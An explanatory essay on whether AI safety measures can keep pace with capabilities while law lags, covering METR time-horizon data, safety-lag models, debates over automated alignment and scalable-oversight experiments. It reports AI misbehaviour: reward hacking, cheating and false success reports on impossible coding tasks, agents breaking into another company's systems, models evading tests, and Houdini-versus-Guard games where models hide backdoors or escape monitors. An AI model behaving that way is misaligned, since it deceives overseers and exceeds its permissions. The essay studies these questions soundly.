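# The pacing problem in AI: can technical safety measures keep up with AI capabilities when law moves more slowly?

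## What the pacing problem is

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and institutions that oversee it. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered AI systems built for specific purposes, such as software that estimates whether a person will reoffend. It did not define general-purpose AI, the kind of model that people can use for almost any task involving language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. In December 2023, in the last weeks of their talks, the EU's negotiators were still fighting over whether the law should cover the models behind such products, according to Tekla Emborg's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

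In AI, the pacing problem concerns the relative speeds of capabilities, technical safety measures and law. Capabilities are what AI systems can do. Technical safety measures are methods that developers build into or around a system to prevent harm. Law means binding rules and the bodies that enforce them. Older writing on the pacing problem compares technology with law and mostly leaves out safety engineering. In AI, safety engineering needs to be considered separately because an engineer can add a filter to a model without waiting for legislation, though people disagree about how much that freedom helps.

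### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The idea dates to 1922, when the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in a book on social change. He argued that when material culture (tools, machines, buildings) changes, non-material culture (customs, beliefs, laws) takes time to adjust, and social problems build up in the meantime.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit explained why it is hard for societies to adjust sooner, as Ogburn's account might suggest they should. People can steer a technology easily early in its life, but they cannot foresee its effects until it is well developed and widely used. By then it is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma.

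Writers on AI policy have a related term, the evidence dilemma. A regulator who acts before the evidence is in risks making a bad rule, but waiting for the evidence risks acting too late. Collingridge described how a technology develops over years or decades, while the evidence dilemma is about someone who must decide now. It gets worse as the technology develops faster, because the harm may occur while the regulator is waiting. The AI Act's first draft shows the risk of acting early. The Commission moved before most governments did, and its draft focused on a kind of system that would soon stop being the main concern.

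The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave the phrase "pacing problem" its current use in 2011. He argued that technologies such as genetics, robotics and nanotechnology were accelerating while law was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were gridlocked, agencies had accumulated so much procedure that they struggled to make rules, and courts were slow. One of his examples was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Opponents asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared a runaway reaction that could destroy the Earth. The court declined to issue an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

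Marchant argued that the mismatch leaves some problems under increasingly obsolete rules and others under no meaningful rules at all. In AI, the 2021 text of the AI Act was already going out of date before it was adopted. Independent auditing of AI companies is closer to the case of absent rules. Requirements for it are only slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and argument in Congress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

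Adam Thierer, an advocate of light regulation, argued in The Bridge (2018) that many supporters of innovation will see the gap as a "pacing benefit", and that their intuition is generally sound, because outdated regulation would otherwise hold back useful products. He cites a rule of thumb from the writer Larry Downes, that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer attributes the widening gap to digital technologies that build on one another, a government that piles new rules on old ones, and a public that soon relies on new tools and resists losing them. This last cause is Collingridge's entrenchment from the customer's point of view. His best example is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft. During the long case, Firefox and Chrome became serious competitors to Microsoft's browser, and this competition achieved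 much of what the government had sought in court.

That argument works where delaying a remedy does little harm and competition pushes towards the same end as the law. It is much weaker for harms that are severe or hard to reverse. Thierer himself accepts that some technologies could do enough damage to need oversight, and for those he prefers soft law, meaning standards, codes and guidance without direct legal force.

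### What counts as a technical safety measure

Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model's capability is what it can do, including things it isn't permitted to do or normally wouldn't do. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be capable of writing it, which matters if someone finds a way around the refusal.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Developers try to improve it mainly through training. A safeguard is a measure against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or using a separate filter to check requests and answers. Even a perfectly obedient model needs safeguards, because its user may intend harm.

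An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Monitoring means watching a system's actions, outputs, or chain of thought while it works. The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Evaluation and monitoring only detect problems, so someone then has to stop the system or fix it.

### Measuring the speed of capabilities

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely shared measure of how fast capabilities grow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

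METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed (for some tasks it has to rely on estimates). It then gives each task to an AI agent, a model with tools that can act over many steps, and runs it six times. Finally it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

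p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer rather than someone who already knows the project.

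The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its growth can be measured by its doubling time. METR's original estimate, covering 2019 to early 2025, was 207 days, or about seven months. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a larger set of tasks and found a similar doubling time for the whole period, but a much shorter one for recent years. The right-hand column below is calculated from the doubling times.

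| Period or reading | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original estimate | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Full series, January 2026 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8 times |

The 89-day figure is probably best treated as the fast end of the range. It is based on data from a short period, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its values for recent models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a figure of four months for the plot before its November revision.

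In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring for a question about pace, where the growth rate matters more than the level. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

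The November revision in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and that models remain weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

A newer estimate suggests that progress has sped up at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, but they regard that figure as very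 uncertain. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, so it does not convert into a new doubling time for the horizon. It may also overstate the change, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

### Safety lag and legal lag

Safety lag is the time between when a capability appears and when an adequate technical measure exists to address it. Legal lag is the time between when a capability or harm appears and when an enforceable rule covers it. A pledge or voluntary standard may reduce the danger in the meantime, but it does not end the legal lag, because nobody can enforce it.

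A lag can become more important without getting longer. Suppose a law takes three years to go from proposal to taking effect. If time horizons double every seven months, they double about five times in that period, and models can handle tasks about 35 times longer at the end than at the start. If they double every four months, the same three years contain nine doublings, and the tasks become 512 times longer. Danger need not rise at the same rate as task length, but these multiples show how much the technology can change while a law is being negotiated.

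Safety work can fall behind in the same way, and METR's own tests are an example. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR released a revision with longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months later, which is enough time for about one and a half doublings at the four-month rate. A single evaluation also takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, partly because people must check whether the agent cheated.

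The pacing problem could get worse through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes a loop in which each model helps build the next one sooner, leaving less time to verify that the new model is safe before it is used in development too. Whether safety lag grows in such a loop depends on whether the models also speed up the checking.

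### Finding safety techniques and using them

The hope that technical safety can keep up while law falls behind assumes both that researchers can find adequate safety techniques in time and that companies will use them in time without being legally required to. Either assumption can fail on its own. A company may leave a sound technique unused because it costs money or delays a release, and a company that wants to use safety techniques may have no adequate ones available.

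The distinction matters for policy because law can do more to get safety techniques used than to get them discovered. If good techniques exist and companies neglect them, the obvious answer is to require their use by law, and the main worry is how long that law takes to arrive. If no adequate technique exists, a legal duty cannot create one, though public research funding might help. Verfassungsblog divides responses to the pacing problem into speeding up oversight and slowing down technology. The case for slowing down is stronger when adequate techniques haven't been found than when companies fail to use them.

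Recent evidence is mixed on whether AI can help find safety techniques. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, among research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, the company's agents completed 23% on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. Agents that can do research might do safety research too. But designing an evaluation takes judgment, and Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

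Whether companies use safety measures that no law requires depends partly on their motives. The documented workweeks that OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, though no law ordered the increase. OpenAI adds that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. So a company can shift effort quickly and voluntarily, and it may do so most readily after something has gone wrong. However, workweeks measure only effort, and more effort may not produce a working safeguard.

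Outside scrutiny also depends on the companies. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones notes that such access is at the discretion of company policies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions still matter for the evidence dilemma, because legislators who wait for evidence are waiting partly for companies to release it.

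Rodriguez explains that Anthropic has also set a threshold for itself, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's estimate for October is about twice the earlier pace, with most of the gain due to AI, which puts the company close to the threshold.

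## The theoretical case that safety can keep up, and the case against

The argument that technical safety can keep pace with capabilities, even if law can't, rests on four premises:

- Safety work happens inside the companies that build the models, so it doesn't have to wait for lawmakers.
- Developers can study each model before they build the next one.
- Better models help with safety research as well as with capability research.
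- Customers won't buy unreliable systems, so companies have a commercial reason to make them behave.

If all four premises hold, safety measures and capabilities improve together, so "co-evolution" is a reasonable name for the argument. Its supporters don't all rely on the same premises, and some premises are much stronger than others.

### Safety work inside the companies

A developer that finds a fault in its model can start fixing it the same day, because it already has the model, the training data and the engineers. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how this might work for models about as capable as human experts. The company trains a model and audits it with several methods, such as trying to provoke bad behaviour and examining the model's internal workings. If an audit finds a warning sign, engineers look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. They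 keep monitoring the model after release and return to the audits if new signs appear.

In a small example reported by Anthropic, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning the model earned credit without doing what the task intended. Anthropic adjusted the training and partially fixed the problem without a regulator having to step in.

Google DeepMind's plan is similar. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) favour measures that fit into how developers already train models, because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but may not be ready in time.

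However, safety work inside a company competes with everything else the company does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that computing power spent on safety can't be used to serve customers or build stronger models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models the period when AI automates AI research, assumes that a lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. This assumed ten-to-one ratio doesn't mean that capabilities advance ten times faster than safety, but a safety team with few resources can make only limited use of quick access to a model.

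Outsiders also rarely check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose results companies may use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

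### Studying each model before the next

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iterative deployment, in which each model release provides lessons for the next. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, today's weak models teach little about the dangerous one to come, and developers can only practise being cautious. OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 model for this reason.

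Shah and colleagues make a related assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They expect no large jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This would let developers test their safety methods and discover flawed assumptions with each model.

The assumption doesn't cover calendar time, which is what matters for the pacing problem. Progress could be smooth relative to computing power and still fit a year's worth of steps into a month. Shah and colleagues consider this acceleration plausible once AI automates research, and they accept that it would leave very little time to notice problems and react. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about competition between developers. If a race doubles the pace, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of frontier models before its successor arrives.

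Critics also object to learning from deployment when a mistake might be catastrophic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a longstanding critic of AI companies' safety plans, argues in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. Fortune (2025) reported a narrower complaint from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who thought OpenAI's document tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

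OpenAI's document partly addresses this. The company says it aims to start reducing risks before they fully materialise and may limit riskier models to trusted users or controlled settings. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. But OpenAI still decides for itself when the risk has become too high, so Brundage's worry about the burden of proof remains.

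OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure. The company's pre-deployment evaluations, which were designed around earlier models, had missed them. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations. Both sides could use this example, because OpenAI learned from the failures and responded, but discovered them only once people were using the model. Developers can keep working this way only if the first occurrence of each new failure is mild enough to recover from.

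### Using better models for safety research

The premise that better models help with safety research has its fullest defence in the essays of Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who now works at Anthropic. Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, names three factors that determine whether AI development goes safely:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves.
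- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

He distinguishes the capability frontier, the most capable AI that a developer has built so far, from the safety range, the most capable AI that it could build safely. Disaster is a risk when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. Safety progress extends the range, restraint holds back the frontier, and risk evaluation tracks both.

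Two feedback loops compete. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the safety loop, developers strengthen the three factors with AI they can already trust, then safely use more capable AI to strengthen them further. Carlsmith hopes the safety loop can either outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain it. If safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labour while AI automates capability research, he expects developers to lose control of their systems, unless they hold back development a great deal or the safety problem turns out to be easy.

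AI models already help with safety by grading other models' answers during training, monitoring chains of thought for signs of cheating, and flagging attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI looks for safety methods that work better as models improve, such as AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws, though it says it has not yet proved that this approach can align superintelligence.

Carlsmith thinks the best time for this work would be a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve the three factors radically but still unable to overpower humanity. If developers can only slow down for a limited time, he suggests they might do so then, when each month of delay yields the most safety research. But he doubts that such a period is guaranteed. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or developers might pass through the sweet spot too fast. He is also sceptical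 of plans to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

A commenter on the essay objected that "safety range" is ambiguous. It could mean what a company could safely build if it did everything right, or what it can safely build with its actual managers and deadlines, which may be far less. Carlsmith replied that he had left out this distinction for simplicity. The distinction matches the difference between finding safety techniques and using them, and AI researchers can help only with finding them.

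Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes an intermediate goal of building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the AI researcher first and use it to finish sooner, and if they couldn't, the AI researcher might still make it possible. The reasoning seems sound, but it assumes that someone can tell whether the AI's research is any good.

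### Failures that nobody notices

When capability research fails, the failure is usually obvious because the model scores badly on a benchmark. Researchers can then change the training and test again. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research lacks this kind of feedback. They point out that nobody can safely put an advanced model where it could do serious damage just to see whether it does.

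Researchers therefore have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge from this evidence how the model will behave in use. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

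Navaie adds that capability and safety claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can show that a model is able to do something by seeing it succeed, but to show that it is safe, they need good evidence that it won't fail badly, even when someone is trying to make it fail. A model that behaves well on 99.9% of requests would still misbehave a thousand times a day if it handled a million requests daily. Aircraft designers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight-hours. Navaie doesn't propose that number for AI, since nobody has the accident data or the well-defined list of failure modes needed to make it meaningful.

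These difficulties could make AI help misleading even if no model is trying to sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps developers assess whether the next is safe to use. A mistaken assessment early in the chain could put a misaligned model in charge of later research.

They also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that reviewers notice, and AI may also make errors that no human would. In one of their examples, an AI doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

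AI researchers built on the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose that ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance is about 10%. A developer that wrongly assumes the errors are independent will be far too confident in the combined result, even if the uncertainty reported in each study is correct.

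Current models make serious errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme test, and people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The worry is about errors on research questions whose correct answers nobody knows.

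Carlsmith replies that much alignment research resembles ordinary science. Researchers can test a new method for detecting deception by running experiments, and people have a good record of judging experimental work. He would automate that kind of research first, then use it to find better ways to check more conceptual work. He also notes that evaluation problems slow down efforts to automate capability research too, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But the solutions might come too late if capability research, which is easier to check, has already accelerated rapidly. The early evidence fits his distinction between experimental and conceptual research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success with failures that researchers could already measure, and cautions that this may not carry over to open-ended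 work.

Anthropic's reply is to use many checks at once. *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that no single method is reliable enough, but expects that about half a dozen well-built and largely independent ones would catch any dangerous misalignment in a model of roughly human-expert ability. The essay acknowledges that each time engineers catch a problem and retrain, they make it slightly more likely that the surviving model is one that happens to evade the tests. This might not matter for thousands of rounds with a full set of excellent checks, but with only two or three, a handful of rounds could be enough to let a dangerous model through. Anthropic also expects the approach to start failing for models well beyond human ability.

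This seems like a good plan for the next few generations of models, provided the checks are independent, which they probably won't be if the same AI systems design and interpret all of them.

### Work that extra researchers cannot speed up

Even unlimited AI labour might not let safety keep up, because some steps take a fixed amount of time. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith argues that the amount of time the AIs have still matters, even if they do most or all of the alignment work.

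For example, suppose a safety project takes 12 months: nine months of research that AI could speed up, and three months of waiting for long test runs to finish, for people to review the findings, or for rare failures to show up in use. If AI did the research 10 times faster, the project would still take almost four months. Even if AI did the research instantly, the project would take three months, so AI could never make it more than four times faster.

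Capability research also involves waiting, such as for training runs. Safety falls behind only if it has more steps that can't be sped up, or if AI learns to do capability research first. Carlsmith worries that there will be too little time and that AI will develop safety-relevant abilities too late. He also worries that companies won't invest enough in safety work. Giving safety teams more computing power would help with underinvestment, but it can't shorten a three-month wait. A pause in capability research could help with such waits, because safety research can continue during it.

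### Customers and harm to other people

The premise that commercial incentives will support safety work is partly right. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) observe that alignment makes a model more useful, since a useful model does what its developer intends, so companies already have strong reasons to pay for this sort of alignment. They therefore advise governments and foundations to support work that reduces large-scale risks instead, because the market is more likely to neglect it.

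GPT-4 shows that developers can make a model helpful before they make it harmless. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards trained it to be harmless. A tester who used the earlier version reported that it tried to satisfy any request, however heinous. When he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version, but a customer who wanted to harm other people might have found it perfectly reliable.

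Partial progress on safety can make things worse because a developer doesn't pay for all the harm its model causes. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose releasing a model earns the developer 10 and also benefits its customers by 10. An accident would cost society 1,000, of which the developer would pay 100. The developer gains from a release if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 2%.

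Suppose that safety work reduces the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%. The developer would have held the model back at 15%, but now releases it, and society faces an expected loss of 50 in return for benefits of 20. If safety work cut the risk to 1%, the release would be worthwhile for everyone. So the problem here is too little safety work, combined with a developer that can ignore most of the damage.

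Partial safety can also lead a developer or government to skip other precautions because the model seems well behaved. Guest and colleagues think these problems are manageable and that alignment work is very beneficial overall. They suggest outside audits, the ability to withdraw a model after release, and licensing systems that let regulators block deployments whose risks exceed what society will accept. These are sensible proposals, but licensing requires law, so for harms that fall on outsiders, the co-evolution argument still depends on the slow institutions it was supposed to do without.

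### Safety as a lasting institutional task

Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, thinks the contest between safety techniques and capabilities gets too much attention. He argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems and institutions could not cause a catastrophe, and if everyone in control of powerful AI were benevolent and responsible. He doubts that either condition will hold, especially because he expects powerful AI to spread, as transformative technologies have in the past.

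Casper's main analogy is nuclear technology. Reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when the people who control them want that, so the nuclear version of the alignment problem is virtually solved. The danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions. Casper also thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. He would therefore prioritize building government capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters. He expects this work never to end.

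Several commenters disagreed. One argued that alignment may not be sufficient but is still necessary, and compared it to high-security biology labs, where the world needs some people to invent good containment, others to persuade labs to use it, and others to question whether the riskiest research should happen at all. Casper replied that he welcomes alignment solutions but thinks leading companies give them too much weight. He considers it more likely than not that current alignment methods are already good enough, and he worries that further progress would speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

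Another commenter objected to the word "neverending", arguing that if people manage to align AI much more capable than they are, it could help solve the coordination problems that make institutions weak today. The commenter expected the difficult period to last a few decades at most in that case. Casper was wary of planning around such a handover to AI, which he thinks unlikely, and said people can easily use the idea to justify harmful actions.

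Casper is persuasive about misuse and concentrated power, which no amount of alignment will prevent. The nuclear analogy is weaker for alignment itself. Engineers can check whether a reactor does what its operators want, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't yet do this reliably for very advanced AI. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents also makes it harder to believe that current methods are sufficient. Readers can accept Casper's case for stronger institutions without believing that current methods are sufficient.

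### Slow diffusion

Casper doubts that technical progress will be enough. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and question whether its capabilities determine how fast it affects society. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, people's decisions to use those products, and the wider spread of use through society, which they call diffusion. New methods can arrive quickly while diffusion takes decades. Since they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, they expect people and institutions to have time to adapt.

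Electricity, one of their historical examples, took nearly 40 years to raise productivity after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise the work and train people differently before electric power made a large difference. By August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, which looked quick by comparison. But most of them used it infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

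Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing.

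This is a good reason to expect hospitals and courts to change more slowly than benchmark scores. However, Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with enforcing many of the limits, including the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Part of the extra time therefore comes from existing laws, which may not cover new kinds of use. They answer that governments can and must regulate dangerous new uses as they appear. They cite the curbs on automated trading, which worked but were introduced only after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge.

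Some risks depend on how fast capabilities advance, regardless of how fast they diffuse. AI companies can use a new model in their own research before any customer has it, and the July break-in happened during a company's own testing. A criminal can also misuse a model before hospitals adopt it.

### A simple model of the gap

A short formula makes it easier to see how a safety lag and the speed of capabilities combine. Suppose that capability doubles every D days, and that safety measures are always adequate to the capabilities of L days ago. If C is today's capability, safety measures can cope with C / 2^(L/D). Dividing the first by the second gives the gap:

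gap = 2^(L/D)

A gap of 1 means safety is fully up to date. A gap of 2 means the best models are twice as capable as the ones safety measures can handle.

The table applies the formula to the doubling times of METR's time horizon, assuming a constant safety lag of 183 days, about half a year. This lag is illustrative, though METR took slightly longer to replace the tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown. The last column gives the lag needed to keep the gap at its original size.

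| Doubling time | Gap with a 183-day lag | Lag that keeps the gap at about 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8 times | 183 days |
| About 4 months | 2.8 times | 108 days |
| 89 days | 4.2 times | 79 days |

A constant safety lag, like a slow law, matters more when capabilities speed up. At the 89-day doubling time, safety researchers would have to work more than twice as fast to keep the gap where it was. But if the doubling time stays the same, a constant lag produces a constant gap, so exponential growth alone doesn't make safety fall further behind.

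That last result depends on measuring the gap as a ratio. Suppose the best model has a 16-hour time horizon and the gap is 1.8, so safety measures can handle about 9 hours, a difference of about 7 hours. If both figures double, the ratio stays the same but the difference grows to about 14 hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the difference, defining the gap as AI capability minus the capability for control. It also warns that such equations are not evidence that capabilities are outpacing control, and that a widening gap doesn't by itself show that protection is inadequate. Both warnings also apply to the ratio. Nobody has a common scale for capability and safety, and danger may not rise in step with time horizons.

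The formula also assumes smooth growth. If a new model were suddenly four times as capable as the last one, a gap of 1.8 would become more than 7, even if researchers had done nothing wrong. This is why Shah and colleagues need to assume approximate continuity. *Agreements Have a Clock* allows for the danger differently, by separating the ongoing risk of using a model from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows.

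The most hopeful omission is that some safety measures may keep working on stronger models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later level of capability. The simple formula can include this by dividing the gap by a safety margin, m:

gap = 2^(L/D) / m

Suppose a monitoring method designed for today's models also works on models four times as capable, so that m is 4. With a lag of 183 days and a doubling time of four months, the gap falls to 0.7, so a replacement arrives before the old method stops working. With a doubling time of 89 days, the gap is just over 1, which leaves a short period without adequate protection. A large margin can therefore make up for slow research, as long as developers know how large the margin is. If a method stops working and nobody notices, developers may keep using it and believe they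 have no gap.

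## What controlled experiments show

A gap between capability and safety matters most if safety techniques work poorly on models stronger than the ones researchers designed them for. Researchers can test this by setting models of different strengths against each other, or by giving many models the same test and checking whether scores change with capability. The results vary a lot between techniques, and sometimes between two ways of scoring the same test.

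### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A company that doesn't yet trust its newest model has to check it with people, with older models, or with both. Supervising a system more capable than the supervisor is known as scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success depends on how much stronger the supervised model is. They had language models play four games, in which a "Houdini" tries to get past oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it:

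- **Mafia:** Five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which other player is secretly the Mafia (the Houdini). The Mafia eliminates one player each night, and everyone talks and votes by day.
- **Debate:** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a Guard acts as judge.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its original tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
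- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

They measured strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

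With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Engels and colleagues also gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and fitted lines showing how much a model's rating in each role rises with its general rating. A 400-point lead in general rating can therefore produce a lead larger or smaller than 400 points in a particular game.

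| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the exception, but a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than tossing a coin.

These percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, not counted from games won. They also assume nested oversight, a favourable procedure in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. The estimates are this low even though Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result in each game. For larger gaps, the estimates are lower still.

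The slopes of the lines are more encouraging. For a single step of oversight, the fitted lines imply that

Houdini's lead in the game = c + m_H × gap + (m_H − m_G) × g

where g is the Guard's general rating, the gap is how far the Houdini's general rating exceeds it, m_H and m_G are the two slopes, and c is a constant for each game. If the gap stays the same while both models improve, only the last term changes. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames the Guard's slope is steeper, so oversight gets easier. In Backdoor Code it gets harder. A safety lag that stays constant in Elo points could therefore become less dangerous over time in some kinds of oversight and more dangerous in others.

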